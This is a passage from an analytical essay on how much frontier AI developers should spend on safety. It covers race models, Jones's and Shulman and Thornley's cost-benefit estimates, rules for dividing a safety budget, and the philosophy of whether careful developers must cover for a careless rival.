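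They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition makes AGI so dangerous that a firm that achieves it loses on average, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may help explain why the heads of AI companies warn about disaster and ask for regulation while continuing to build. A rule that slowed everyone could leave all of them better off, so a chief executive might support one out of self-interest.

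More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to avoid losing that gain, so it puts part of any extra money or compute into making the system safe. In a crowded race, firms use the extra resources to get ahead.

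A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms by reducing safety as well as speed. This is a real objection to a general cap on the computing power a developer may buy or use, but it applies less to a cap on capability research alone, which would leave a company free to spend as much as it liked on safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. But a regulator would have to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number, and nobody can measure the chance of disaster or the value of winning well enough to say whether five or six American developers are too many.

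In both models, competing firms go faster than they would choose to go together, and extra firms usually increase the danger. The models differ in what a company gives up to speed up. In Gan's model, the company diverts compute from customers and the safety share stays at 5 per cent, so racing is dangerous because it leaves too little time to learn. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the company takes resources directly from safety. A minimum safety share would therefore address the main problem in their model, but only part of the problem in Gan's.

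The two models also differ in how a new entrant affects compute. In Gan's model, each added company brings its own, whereas in the other model the companies divide what the industry already has. A real new developer does some of both, since it raises new money but also competes for scarce chips and researchers. A catastrophe in Gan's model only reduces a company's value to zero, so no company in the model ever races towards an outcome it expects to be worse than nothing.

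Neither model lets firms react to one another during the race. For example, a company in Gan's model can't speed up when a rival pulls ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time.

In some models, by contrast, adding competitors can reduce the risk. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The level of risk that the competitors can settle on depends only on the most reckless of them. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can mean less risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a bigger field. If differences in capability matter much more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five can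 reduce the risk, for instance from 3 to about 1.3 per cent when μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5.

That exception probably doesn't describe frontier AI well. Developers publish test scores and can often try each other's models within hours of release, so they have a fairly good idea of who is ahead, at least among released models. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams always increased the danger when every team knew all the teams' capabilities. Reducing the number of developers would therefore probably weaken the race, but going from six to five may achieve little. In Gan's baseline, the risk is the same with five companies as with four, and it falls substantially only with three or two.

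## What a fair share would be

A developer's fair share is what it would owe if every developer did its part. Calculating it requires estimating how much total safety spending is worthwhile, then choosing a rule for dividing that total among developers. Economists have done most of the work on estimating the total, while the most useful work on dividing it comes from philosophers who study who should pay for climate change.

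### Jones's estimate of the total

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), uses the Covid-19 pandemic as its starting point. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk as Covid-19 did, so Jones asks how much it would make sense to spend on reducing it.

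The calculation requires a value for a human life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. They infer this figure from the choices people make about small risks. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 in extra pay, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

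That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending removes only part of it. Jones therefore writes the risk that remains after spending *x* as

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever eliminate, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1 per cent over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.

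| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and in 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent. In 33 per cent it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

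However, these results don't seem to follow from Jones's inputs. Ten years of spending at 15.8 per cent of GDP would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The problem appears to be a mismatch of units. The equations count income and spending by the decade but express the value of a life as a multiple of one year's consumption, which makes the benefit look about ten times too large relative to the cost. The simulations use the same equations, so the 65 per cent figure is probably much too high.

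The basic approach still works if one compares costs and benefits directly. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost the average American about $8,500, so it is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would lower a 1 per cent risk by about 0.034 points, which isn't enough, and a 5 per cent risk by about 0.17 points, which is twice what is needed. It would break even at a starting risk of about 2.5 per cent. The surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites have medians of 5 or 10 per cent, so someone who trusts them could still support spending at least 1 per cent of GDP. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could support that much only if they also believed that safety spending works better than Jones assumed.

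In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but doubts its comparison with Covid-19. People could count the deaths from the virus and knew what the response cost, whereas an AI catastrophe is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also questions the surveys, since people's answers about small probabilities depend on how the question is framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, complained that many questions in the largest survey took an existential-risk perspective. These doubts about the surveys matter little for Jones's baseline risk of 1 per cent, which is well below the survey medians, but they matter more when the argument needs a risk of 2.5 per cent.

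Lashkari also objects that safety spending isn't separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how fast AI advances, and Jones leaves out the loss from delaying AI's benefits. Lashkari adds that all American investment in AI came to about 1 per cent of GDP, the same as Jones's minimum for safety. That makes the minimum look implausible as a budget for developers alone, but less so for a country, since the United States already spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on climate change.

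Jones also treats the decision as a single choice with known odds. Nobody knows the odds, and Lashkari notes that a cautious planner might prepare for the worst plausible estimate, which would raise spending. Societies can also adjust their spending as AI develops and they learn more about the danger, which is a good reason to begin with research on how large the risk is before committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

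### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same value-of-life method to specific measures. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 per cent, or ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

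They describe a package of measures that the American government could fund for less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
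2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, which is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test even with these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than $3 trillion. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

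The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also implies roughly ten times as much protection per dollar as Jones's baseline, so the two estimates differ most on the effectiveness of spending.

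Most of the $400 billion would go to biosecurity, for example to prototype vaccines and systems that detect new pathogens in waste water. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is an easy test to pass, and it makes a stronger case for some public spending on AI safety than Jones's much larger numbers do. The $10 billion is their guess at what the programme would cost, not an estimate of the most that would be worth spending.

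### The proposal to spend a third

A target for developers can also be set as a share of what they already spend on research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists, asked leading developers for the same minimum and asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion.

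Bengio and colleagues argue that training bigger models won't by itself solve problems such as how to oversee a system that can produce convincing but false answers. Those problems need dedicated research, but only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, so much useful work probably remained. They also think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Bengio told Insurance Journal (2023) that the investment had to come quickly because "AI is progressing much faster than the precautions taken". Gillian Hadfield, another member of the group, called one-third a minimum in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

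These are good reasons to spend much more than developers did in 2023, but they don't explain why the figure should be a third instead of a fifth or a half. The closest explanation is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Yet a company that met the target could still spend twice as much on capability research as on safety. The target also covers work on bias and ethical use as well as catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, according to VentureBeat.

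Other proposals set very different percentages. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that developers use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, so safety would get at least five times as much. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that little would go wrong if developers secretly used all of it to improve their models. Developers would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, so that any capability research disguised as safety work would help their competitors too.

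Any fixed percentage also scales with a company's budget rather than with the danger its models pose. A small company with one very dangerous model would owe less than a company that trains many harmless ones. The best percentage also changes over time. The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, because holding capability research to a constant share slows progress mostly at low capability levels, when extra time is less valuable. Gan finds that when safety compute comes out of what customers would have used, a developer should use relatively more of it early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger.

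Still, a percentage is easy to announce. If the company says what it is a percentage of, it is also harder for managers to cut quietly than a discretionary budget like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on. A percentage can therefore be a useful minimum, provided nobody treats reaching it as proof that the company is spending enough.

### Spending until the next unit isn't worth it

Economists would apply Samuelson's rule for public goods, which says that safety spending should rise until another dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm, counting everyone's losses.

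Suppose that an industry can buy safety in blocks of $4 billion a year. These numbers are invented.

| Block of spending | Harm it prevents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First $4 billion | $40 billion | $36 billion |
| Second $4 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Third $4 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Fourth $4 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |

The industry should buy three blocks, for a total of $12 billion. The fourth would cost another $4 billion and prevent less than $4 billion of harm, even though all four together would prevent $60 billion of harm for $16 billion. For the same reason, a company can't justify a small safety budget by showing that its average project achieves little. The budget should depend on whether the next project would be worth its cost.

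A result from computer security gives a rough upper limit. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions about how protection works, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss. It is often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. If the limit also holds for catastrophic risk, a 1 per cent risk of death, valued at $100,000 a person, would justify spending at most about $37,000 a person in total. Jones's baseline is far higher, at about $134,000.

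The marginal rule is difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of the harm. A developer can use its own records to estimate the harm from everyday failures, such as coding agents that delete files. No such records exist for a global catastrophe, and estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more. The rule can't produce a precise total from these estimates, but it requires people who disagree about the total to say whether they disagree about the risk, the value of avoiding it or the effectiveness of the spending.

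### Four ways to divide $12 billion

Suppose the $12 billion is right and three developers have to pay it. Developer A earns 60 per cent of the industry's revenue and creates 20 per cent of the risk. B earns 30 per cent and creates 30 per cent. C earns 10 per cent but creates half the risk, because it has a strong model and weak safeguards.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
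| Ability to pay, measured by revenue | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Benefit received, measured by revenue | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Risk created | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.0 billion |

**Equal shares** are the easiest to administer. Nobody has to measure risk or agree on what counts as revenue, and no company can lower its bill by hiring better lawyers. But equal shares can be unfair when companies' circumstances differ. If the industry's revenue is $100 billion, an equal share of $4 billion is about 7 per cent of A's revenue and 40 per cent of C's. Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* shows that even an equal rate can be too harsh. In Shue's example, three parties have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and each pays a third of its income. The poorest is left with $600 but needs $750 to survive.

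That example has less force for companies, which, unlike people, have no right to survive. If C can't afford to build frontier models safely, it can stop building them. But equal shares also reward mergers. If B and C merged, the two remaining companies would owe $6 billion each, so B and C would save $2 billion without making anything safer.

**Ability to pay** puts the largest burden on those who will feel it least. Shue considers it basic to fairness that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. In the table, all three pay 12 per cent of revenue, whereas Shue would charge richer parties a higher rate. Ability to pay also avoids arguments about blame. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, notes that nobody has to trace who caused a problem to find out who can afford to pay for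 its effects.

The philosophers' main complaint is that once we ignore who contributed to the problem, it is hard to say why the rich in particular owe the money (Blog of the APA, 2021). The rule can also discourage good behaviour. A may earn more than C partly because customers trust its safer models, and A would then pay six times as much as C, which creates half the danger. Shue replies to a similar objection that fairness and incentives are separate matters. That is true, but when the money is meant to reduce risk, charging careful companies more for their success undermines that aim. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability to pay, since a start-up can have large sales and even larger losses.

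*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* lists **benefit received** as one of the three main principles that climate ethicists have settled on, along with ability to pay and making polluters pay. Its appeal is that a company shouldn't keep the profits of a dangerous activity while other people bear the risk, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

The trouble is deciding which benefit to count. Counting revenue gives the same answer as ability to pay, but C may be taking risks to win a future market worth far more than its present sales, and $1.2 billion would then be much too low. Nearly all the benefit of safety itself goes to people outside the industry, so if we count that, the public would owe most of the $12 billion for protection against risks that the companies chose to create.

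A share based on **risk created** follows the polluter-pays principle. Shue compares it to teaching children to clean up their own mess. His two reasons are that people who have to clean up will make less mess, and that leaving it for others treats them as servants. For AI, this rule also puts pressure on C, the company that most needs to change.

The risk is hard to measure. Caney discusses the same problem for climate change, where it is hard to predict how much harm emissions will cause and to trace particular harms to particular emitters. The problem is worse for AI, since scientists can at least measure emissions. Every developer would argue that its own models were the safest, and no regulator could prove that C creates 50 per cent of the risk rather than 35. Caney answers that a principle can be right even when it is hard to apply. Besides, anyone who wants to prevent a harm has to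 find out what causes it, whichever rule decides who pays.

Early industrialists could also say in their defence that they couldn't have known what carbon dioxide would do. Frontier developers can hardly say the same when their own chief executives warn of catastrophe. A developer might still be excusably ignorant of a particular flaw. In such cases, Shue distinguishes between responsibility and punishment. It isn't unfair to ask someone to pay for damage they couldn't foresee, but charging them double would be unfair because it would punish them.

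If the total is fixed, developers pay more when one of the others becomes safer. Suppose that C halves its risk and the total stays at $12 billion. C's bill falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, but A's rises from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion and B's from $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion. A fixed charge for each unit of risk avoids this. C's bill would then fall to $3 billion and the others' would stay the same. The total would drop to $9 billion, which may be reasonable when there is less risk left to reduce.

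Of the four, risk created seems the best main rule, because developers choose how much risk to take and can lower their bills by taking less. Caney concludes that for climate change, ability to pay should supplement the polluter-pays principle, and some mixture makes sense here too, if only because nobody can measure AI risk well. Weighting the two rules equally would charge A $4.8 billion and B and C $3.6 billion each. B owes $3.6 billion under either rule, so it can't cite uncertainty about which to use as a reason to wait.

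All these figures are based on everyone paying, and what A owes if C refuses is a separate problem. They also cover only who pays, not who does the work. It might be fair for A to pay for research that is most useful to C.

### What governments and customers owe

There is a good case for governments to pay part of the total, because most of the benefit goes to the public and taxes usually pay for public goods. Governments have spent very little so far. The University of Oxford reported that the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) had an annual budget of $10 million in 2024, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. Countries can afford more together than alone. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would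 be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

On the other hand, a government that pays for a developer's safeguards is covering a cost the developer created, and it makes risky projects cheaper. A sensible division would have governments pay for what society needs whichever companies build AI, such as open research, staff who can test models independently and defences against pandemics. Developers would pay to make their own systems safe. If governments covered a quarter of the $12 billion this way, A, B and C would pay $1.8 billion, $2.7 billion and $4.5 billion if the remaining $9 billion were split by risk, or $5.4 billion, $2.7 billion and $0.9 billion if it were split by revenue.

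Governments could also raise their share of the funding from the industry. Jones asks whether they should tax graphics processors (GPUs) and spend the revenue on safety research. Chips are much easier to count than risk is to measure, and the biggest developers would pay the most. But the tax would be the same for a chip that runs safety tests as for one that trains a dangerous model, so it would not reward developers for being careful. It would also fall on users who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as weather forecasters.

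If the price of AI covered the danger to everyone else, customers would bear part of the cost without owing a separate contribution, and heavy users would bear the most. Current prices probably don't cover that danger, so they would have to rise. Benefiting from AI is a weak reason to ask customers for a separate contribution, because they have already paid for what they use. Shue gives a similar reply to the claim that poor countries should help pay for climate damage because they gained from the medicines and technology that industry produced: they mostly paid for those things already.

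A developer can also move chips from serving customers to safety research. Gan compares this with taking the chips from capability research, and measures both by the services customers lose for a given reduction in danger. Slowing capability research delays better models and the day when that research is finished and its chips become available to customers. If customers can use nearly all those chips, they lose less when safety compute is taken from them now. If many of the chips would be unsuitable for them, capability research should contribute as well. In Gan's baseline, the threshold between these cases is where customers would end up with 63.5 per cent of all compute.

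The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. When its share is above about 64 per cent, Gan finds that research is the cheaper source of safety compute, even if customers could use every chip freed from it. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this developer should look for extra safety compute in its research budget first. That would also be fairer, since the developer, not its customers, chose how fast to advance.

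## Whether developers should do more than their fair share

Suppose developer C refuses to pay any of the $12 billion. A and B can pay only their own fair shares and leave some of the safety work undone, or they can also pay C's share, which philosophers call taking up the slack. The extra cost depends on the rule for dividing the total.

| Rule | Fair shares of A and B | What A and B pay if they cover C's share |
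|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.2 billion and $3.6 billion | $8.0 billion and $4.0 billion |
| Equal shares | $4.0 billion and $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion and $6.0 billion |
| Risk created | $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion | $4.8 billion and $7.2 billion |

The rule that puts the most pressure on a dangerous company also leaves the most for the others to cover if that company defaults. Under the revenue rule, C owes a tenth of the total, so covering its share raises the others' bills by a ninth. Under the risk rule, C owes half, so covering its share doubles their bills. If the industry earns $100 billion, B would then pay 24 per cent of its $30 billion revenue.

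Closing the gap would still be worthwhile for society. If A and B stopped at their risk-based shares, the industry would spend only $6 billion. Based on the earlier figures for the harm each block of spending prevents, the missing $6 billion would have prevented about $11 billion of harm. That doesn't mean A and B owe the money. The philosophers who have debated whether anyone must do more than their fair share wrote about famine, refugees and climate change, not AI companies, so every conclusion below about developers is an inference from their arguments.

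### The case for stopping at a fair share

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, considered an early version of the argument, about refugees in East Bengal:

1. If everyone in my circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough food, shelter and medical care.
2. I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances.
3. So I have no obligation to give more than £5.

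Singer accepts both premises but points out that the first only describes what would happen if everyone gave. The argument therefore shows only that a person would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5. Most people give nothing, so giving more than £5 still prevents suffering.

Liam Murphy made a stronger case in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) by changing whose duty it is. With help from the summary by Kugelberg and Stemplowska in *Partial Compliance Theory*, the argument goes roughly like this:

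1. The duty to help people in need belongs to everyone who is able to help, as a group, and not to each of them separately.
2. Each member owes a fair part of what the group owes.
3. A fair part is the sacrifice a member would make if every member complied.
4. So if some members default, the others don't owe a larger sacrifice.

The conclusion limits the cost to each member but doesn't specify what they should do. The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) makes this clear in a reply to a reader who thought the view required people to act as if everyone were complying. Murphy could accept that A should spend its $2.4 billion differently once C has defaulted, perhaps on defences against C's models, as long as A doesn't have to spend more.

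Murphy objects to utilitarianism because it asks more of those who do their part whenever others fail to do theirs. Murphy sees this as a kind of unfairness, but hesitates to call it unfair in the ordinary sense. As Horton (2011) explains in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Murphy's reason is that a principle telling everyone to do as much good as they can makes the same demand on those who comply and those who don't. Horton replies with the example of a prisoner who does a month of extra work in return for extra rations, but the warden then insists on a second month. The warden can't defend this by saying that every prisoner gets the same treatment. For Horton, fairness means sharing a burden among everyone who should contribute, including those who refuse. That seems right, so A and B have a complaint if they end up paying for C.

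Murphy's view is hard to accept in emergencies. Suppose two adults could each save one of two drowning children, and one adult walks away. According to *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (Schwenkenbecher, 2013), Murphy holds that the remaining adult has no duty to save the second child. Murphy explains our reaction as horror at the character of someone who could watch a child drown, rather than a judgement that they have broken a duty. Kugelberg and Stemplowska interpret Murphy as allowing exceptions for some special emergencies, but not for recurring ones.

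They also raise Victor Tadros's problem with the third premise. Ten adults stand beside a pond in which ten children are drowning, and one of the adults saves all ten at no cost. The other nine adults no longer owe a rescue, because no children are left to save, so what each person owes depends partly on what others have already done. If other people's help can reduce a person's duty, it is hard to see why their failure to help could never increase it.

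A commenter on the 2008 blog post gave an example more relevant to AI. On Murphy's view, ordinary Germans in the 1930s had no duty to sacrifice anything to stop the Holocaust, because there would have been no Holocaust to stop if everyone had done their part. Similarly, if every developer were careful, nobody would need defences against a careless developer's models, so A's fair share of the cost of those defences, calculated as if everyone complied, would be zero.

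David Miller defends a different limit in *Taking up the slack?* (2013), which considers people who could avert a harm together and who each know their fair share, when some of them shirk. The argument depends on who is responsible:

1. People who default could have done their part. Unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's path, they are moral agents.
2. Their share therefore remains their responsibility.
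3. Making others pay it as a matter of justice would treat that responsibility as if it had passed to them.
4. So justice requires those who comply to do only their own share.

As Schwenkenbecher explains, Miller thinks those who have done their fair share can still have a "humanitarian obligation" to do more for the victims, which gives them a good reason to act but gives nobody the right to force them. For AI, this distinction would matter mostly to governments. A would have a good reason to fund the research that C neglected, but a regulator that charged A for C's share would be treating A unjustly.

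Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer that we don't usually treat a wrongdoer's responsibility as a reason to refuse to help the victims. A hospital treats someone with a stab wound even though the attacker should never have caused it. C can remain fully responsible for failing to do its fair share while A also has a duty to do something about the result.

### Why others think there is a duty to do more

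Singer argues that people should do more because of the harm that remains. People who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant should do so, however many others could have helped. This doesn't lead to everyone giving everything they have, because people who can see what others have given owe only what is still needed. The 2008 blog post adds that although it may be unfair for A to have to pay more because C won't, it is much more unfair for people who had no part in the decision to suffer a disaster because of it.

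Zofia Stemplowska's argument starts from two facts about a rescue, that someone is in dire need and that someone else can help without taking on an unreasonable burden. If one adult can easily save all ten children in the pond, it doesn't matter whether the other nine adults walked away or a fallen tree kept them from reaching the shore. She and Kugelberg accept that a fair division of the work would be better, but they think unfairness between the helpers is unlikely to cancel the duty to help when the need is serious enough and the burden light enough.

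Anja Karnein separates what A owes the people in danger from what A and C owe each other. C's failure to do its share gives A a grievance against C, but the people in danger did nothing to deserve losing A's help. Karnein can therefore agree with Murphy that taking up the slack is unfair, and with Miller that responsibility stays with C, and still hold that A should take it up. Finley is inclined to agree in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), and would treat the unfairness as a factor in what compensation C owes, not as a reason against A's duty to help.

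Horton thinks the unfairness counts against the duty, and counts more as the extra cost rises. Saving a life easily outweighs a small extra cost, but a large one might be decisive even if the benefit to others is great. Under the revenue rule, covering for C costs B an extra $0.4 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of its revenue, and Horton and Karnein would probably agree that B should pay. Under the risk rule, it costs B an extra $3.6 billion, or 12 per cent of revenue, and they might well disagree about whether it should. Even on Karnein's view, B's duty would have some limit, since a cost can be too high for reasons unrelated to fairness.

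Finley introduces the idea of burden dumping. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are nearby, and one adult does nothing because the other can just manage to save both. Nobody drowns, but the idle adult has still wronged the child they had a duty to save and the rescuer who had to do the idle adult's share. Finley concludes that the unfairness comes from the person who shirks and not, as Murphy and Miller suppose, from the moral principle that requires the rescuer to save the second child as well.

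Blame is harder to assign when several people shirk. In Finley's example, three swimmers find six drowning children, and each swimmer can save two easily or three at most. One swimmer saves three while Jones and Smith do nothing. Jones could say that the rescuer would have saved three even if Jones had helped, because Smith was doing nothing, and Smith could say the same about Jones. Finley compares this with an election, in which every vote for the winner contributes to the victory even if no single vote decides it. Jones and Smith are both to blame if each had a fair opportunity to act. Two careless developers could try the same excuse, and Finley's answer would apply to them too. A company would have a defence if it couldn't afford its share, but not if it spent the money on training its next model faster.

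Finley doesn't say how much slack anyone must take up. But if C has wronged A and B as well as the public, A and B can demand something in return. Schwenkenbecher similarly argues that countries that do more about climate change now may be entitled to compensation or a lighter burden later. Under the risk rule, C would owe A $2.4 billion and B $3.6 billion. A and B probably couldn't collect this money without a law, and after a global catastrophe there would be nobody to collect from. But a government that later taxed developers to fund safety could credit them for what they had already spent.

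The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a known duty to cover for defaulters would tempt more people to default. Finley replies that they would still be doing wrong, because knowing that others will step in doesn't cancel anyone's original share. But Finley admits to having nothing to say about whether more people would be tempted. For a company, the temptation would be mostly financial, and its strength depends on how rivals actually respond.

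### Developers create the danger

Frontier developers build the systems that might cause the disaster, so they aren't bystanders like the adults at the pond, who didn't push the children in. This difference changes the argument more than any of the disagreements above.

Murphy's argument covers only duties to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that each person has a duty not to harm, whatever anyone else does. Schwenkenbecher uses this difference to argue against applying Murphy's limit to greenhouse gas emissions. Emitting can be a form of harm, even if one country's emissions would do little damage alone, so the duty to cut emissions is stricter than a duty to help strangers.

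A developer seems to have two duties. The first is not to impose serious danger on other people, which requires it to test its own models, guard their weights, monitor what they do and hold them back when they are too dangerous. The second is to contribute to work that protects everyone, such as research into better training methods. If a rival neglects its duties, the developer may have to contribute more to this shared work, but it still has no excuse to neglect its own models.

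A developer can't meet its duty not to impose danger just by paying its fair share. The duty doesn't require reducing the risk to zero, since every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians. But if A has spent its $2.4 billion and its next model is still unacceptably dangerous, A has to spend more or wait, and the fact that C has spent nothing doesn't make A's model safer. C's conduct can also make A's duty stricter. If A knows that C copies published capability research and leaves out the safeguards, A has a stronger reason to keep such research private.

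The distinction also changes how much a company owes. Suppose $9 billion of the $12 billion is for making the three companies' own systems safe, $3 billion is for shared research, and the companies split both amounts according to risk.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own systems | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Shared research | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.0 billion |

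If C pays nothing, A and B can cover its $1.5 billion of shared research, which raises their totals to $3.0 billion and $4.5 billion, a quarter more than their fair shares instead of double. They can't spend the other $4.5 billion for C, because they can't monitor C's models or lock its data centres without its cooperation. Emissions are different, since Norway can cut a tonne of carbon dioxide in place of a tonne that Australia doesn't cut. Schwenkenbecher's argument carries over well to shared research but poorly to safeguards inside another company.

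A and B could still do something about C's missing safeguards. Schwenkenbecher notes that countries can take up slack by helping others cut their emissions. Similarly, A could give C a monitoring tool that is cheap to run, or pay independent researchers to test C's public models. C's default may also change which shared work is most useful. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate the general point with a pill that cures a patient's pain but causes even worse nausea unless taken with a second pill. If the second pill runs out, the patient shouldn't assume that taking the first alone is the next best option. The $3 billion research budget was based on C's models having safeguards. Without them, vaccines and early detection of new pathogens may deserve more money, and some of the original projects less.

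A and B may also be partly responsible for the danger from C, because their own speed gives C a reason to hurry and they may have published methods that C uses. Part of what looks like generosity towards the public may therefore be closer to repairing damage they helped to cause, though it would be very difficult to say how much.

Schwenkenbecher gives two further reasons for taking up the slack on climate change: failing to act would be a serious injustice to the victims, and its effects would be irreversible. Irreversibility matters because those who do their share could otherwise press the defaulters to do the remaining work later, instead of doing it themselves. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (Hohl and Roser 2011) similarly argues that the human rights violations threatened by climate change give countries a reason to take up the slack, even though doing so is unfair. A global catastrophe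 caused by AI would be at least as irreversible as climate change, and most of its victims would have had no say in how AI was built. Both reasons therefore apply strongly to AI, but only if the extra work would reduce the risk.

### Can a careful developer make up for its risk by displacing a careless one?

A careful developer might reply that it already does more than its share just by competing. If A left the market, its customers and researchers might go to C, so A could claim that it makes the world safer even though its own models are somewhat dangerous. Anthropic has long used roughly this argument to defend building frontier models. If the argument is sound, A shouldn't spend so much on safety that C overtakes it.

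In the earlier three-developer example, two careful developers, A and B, each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one, C, had a 10 per cent chance. Without A, the chance that B or C causes a catastrophe would be 11.8 per cent. If A competes, it adds its own 2 per cent risk, so it makes the world safer only if it lowers C's risk from 10 to below about 8.2 per cent. If A cuts its safety spending to keep up and its own risk rises to 5 per cent, it would have to lower C's risk to below about 5.3 per cent. The argument therefore weakens as A becomes less careful.

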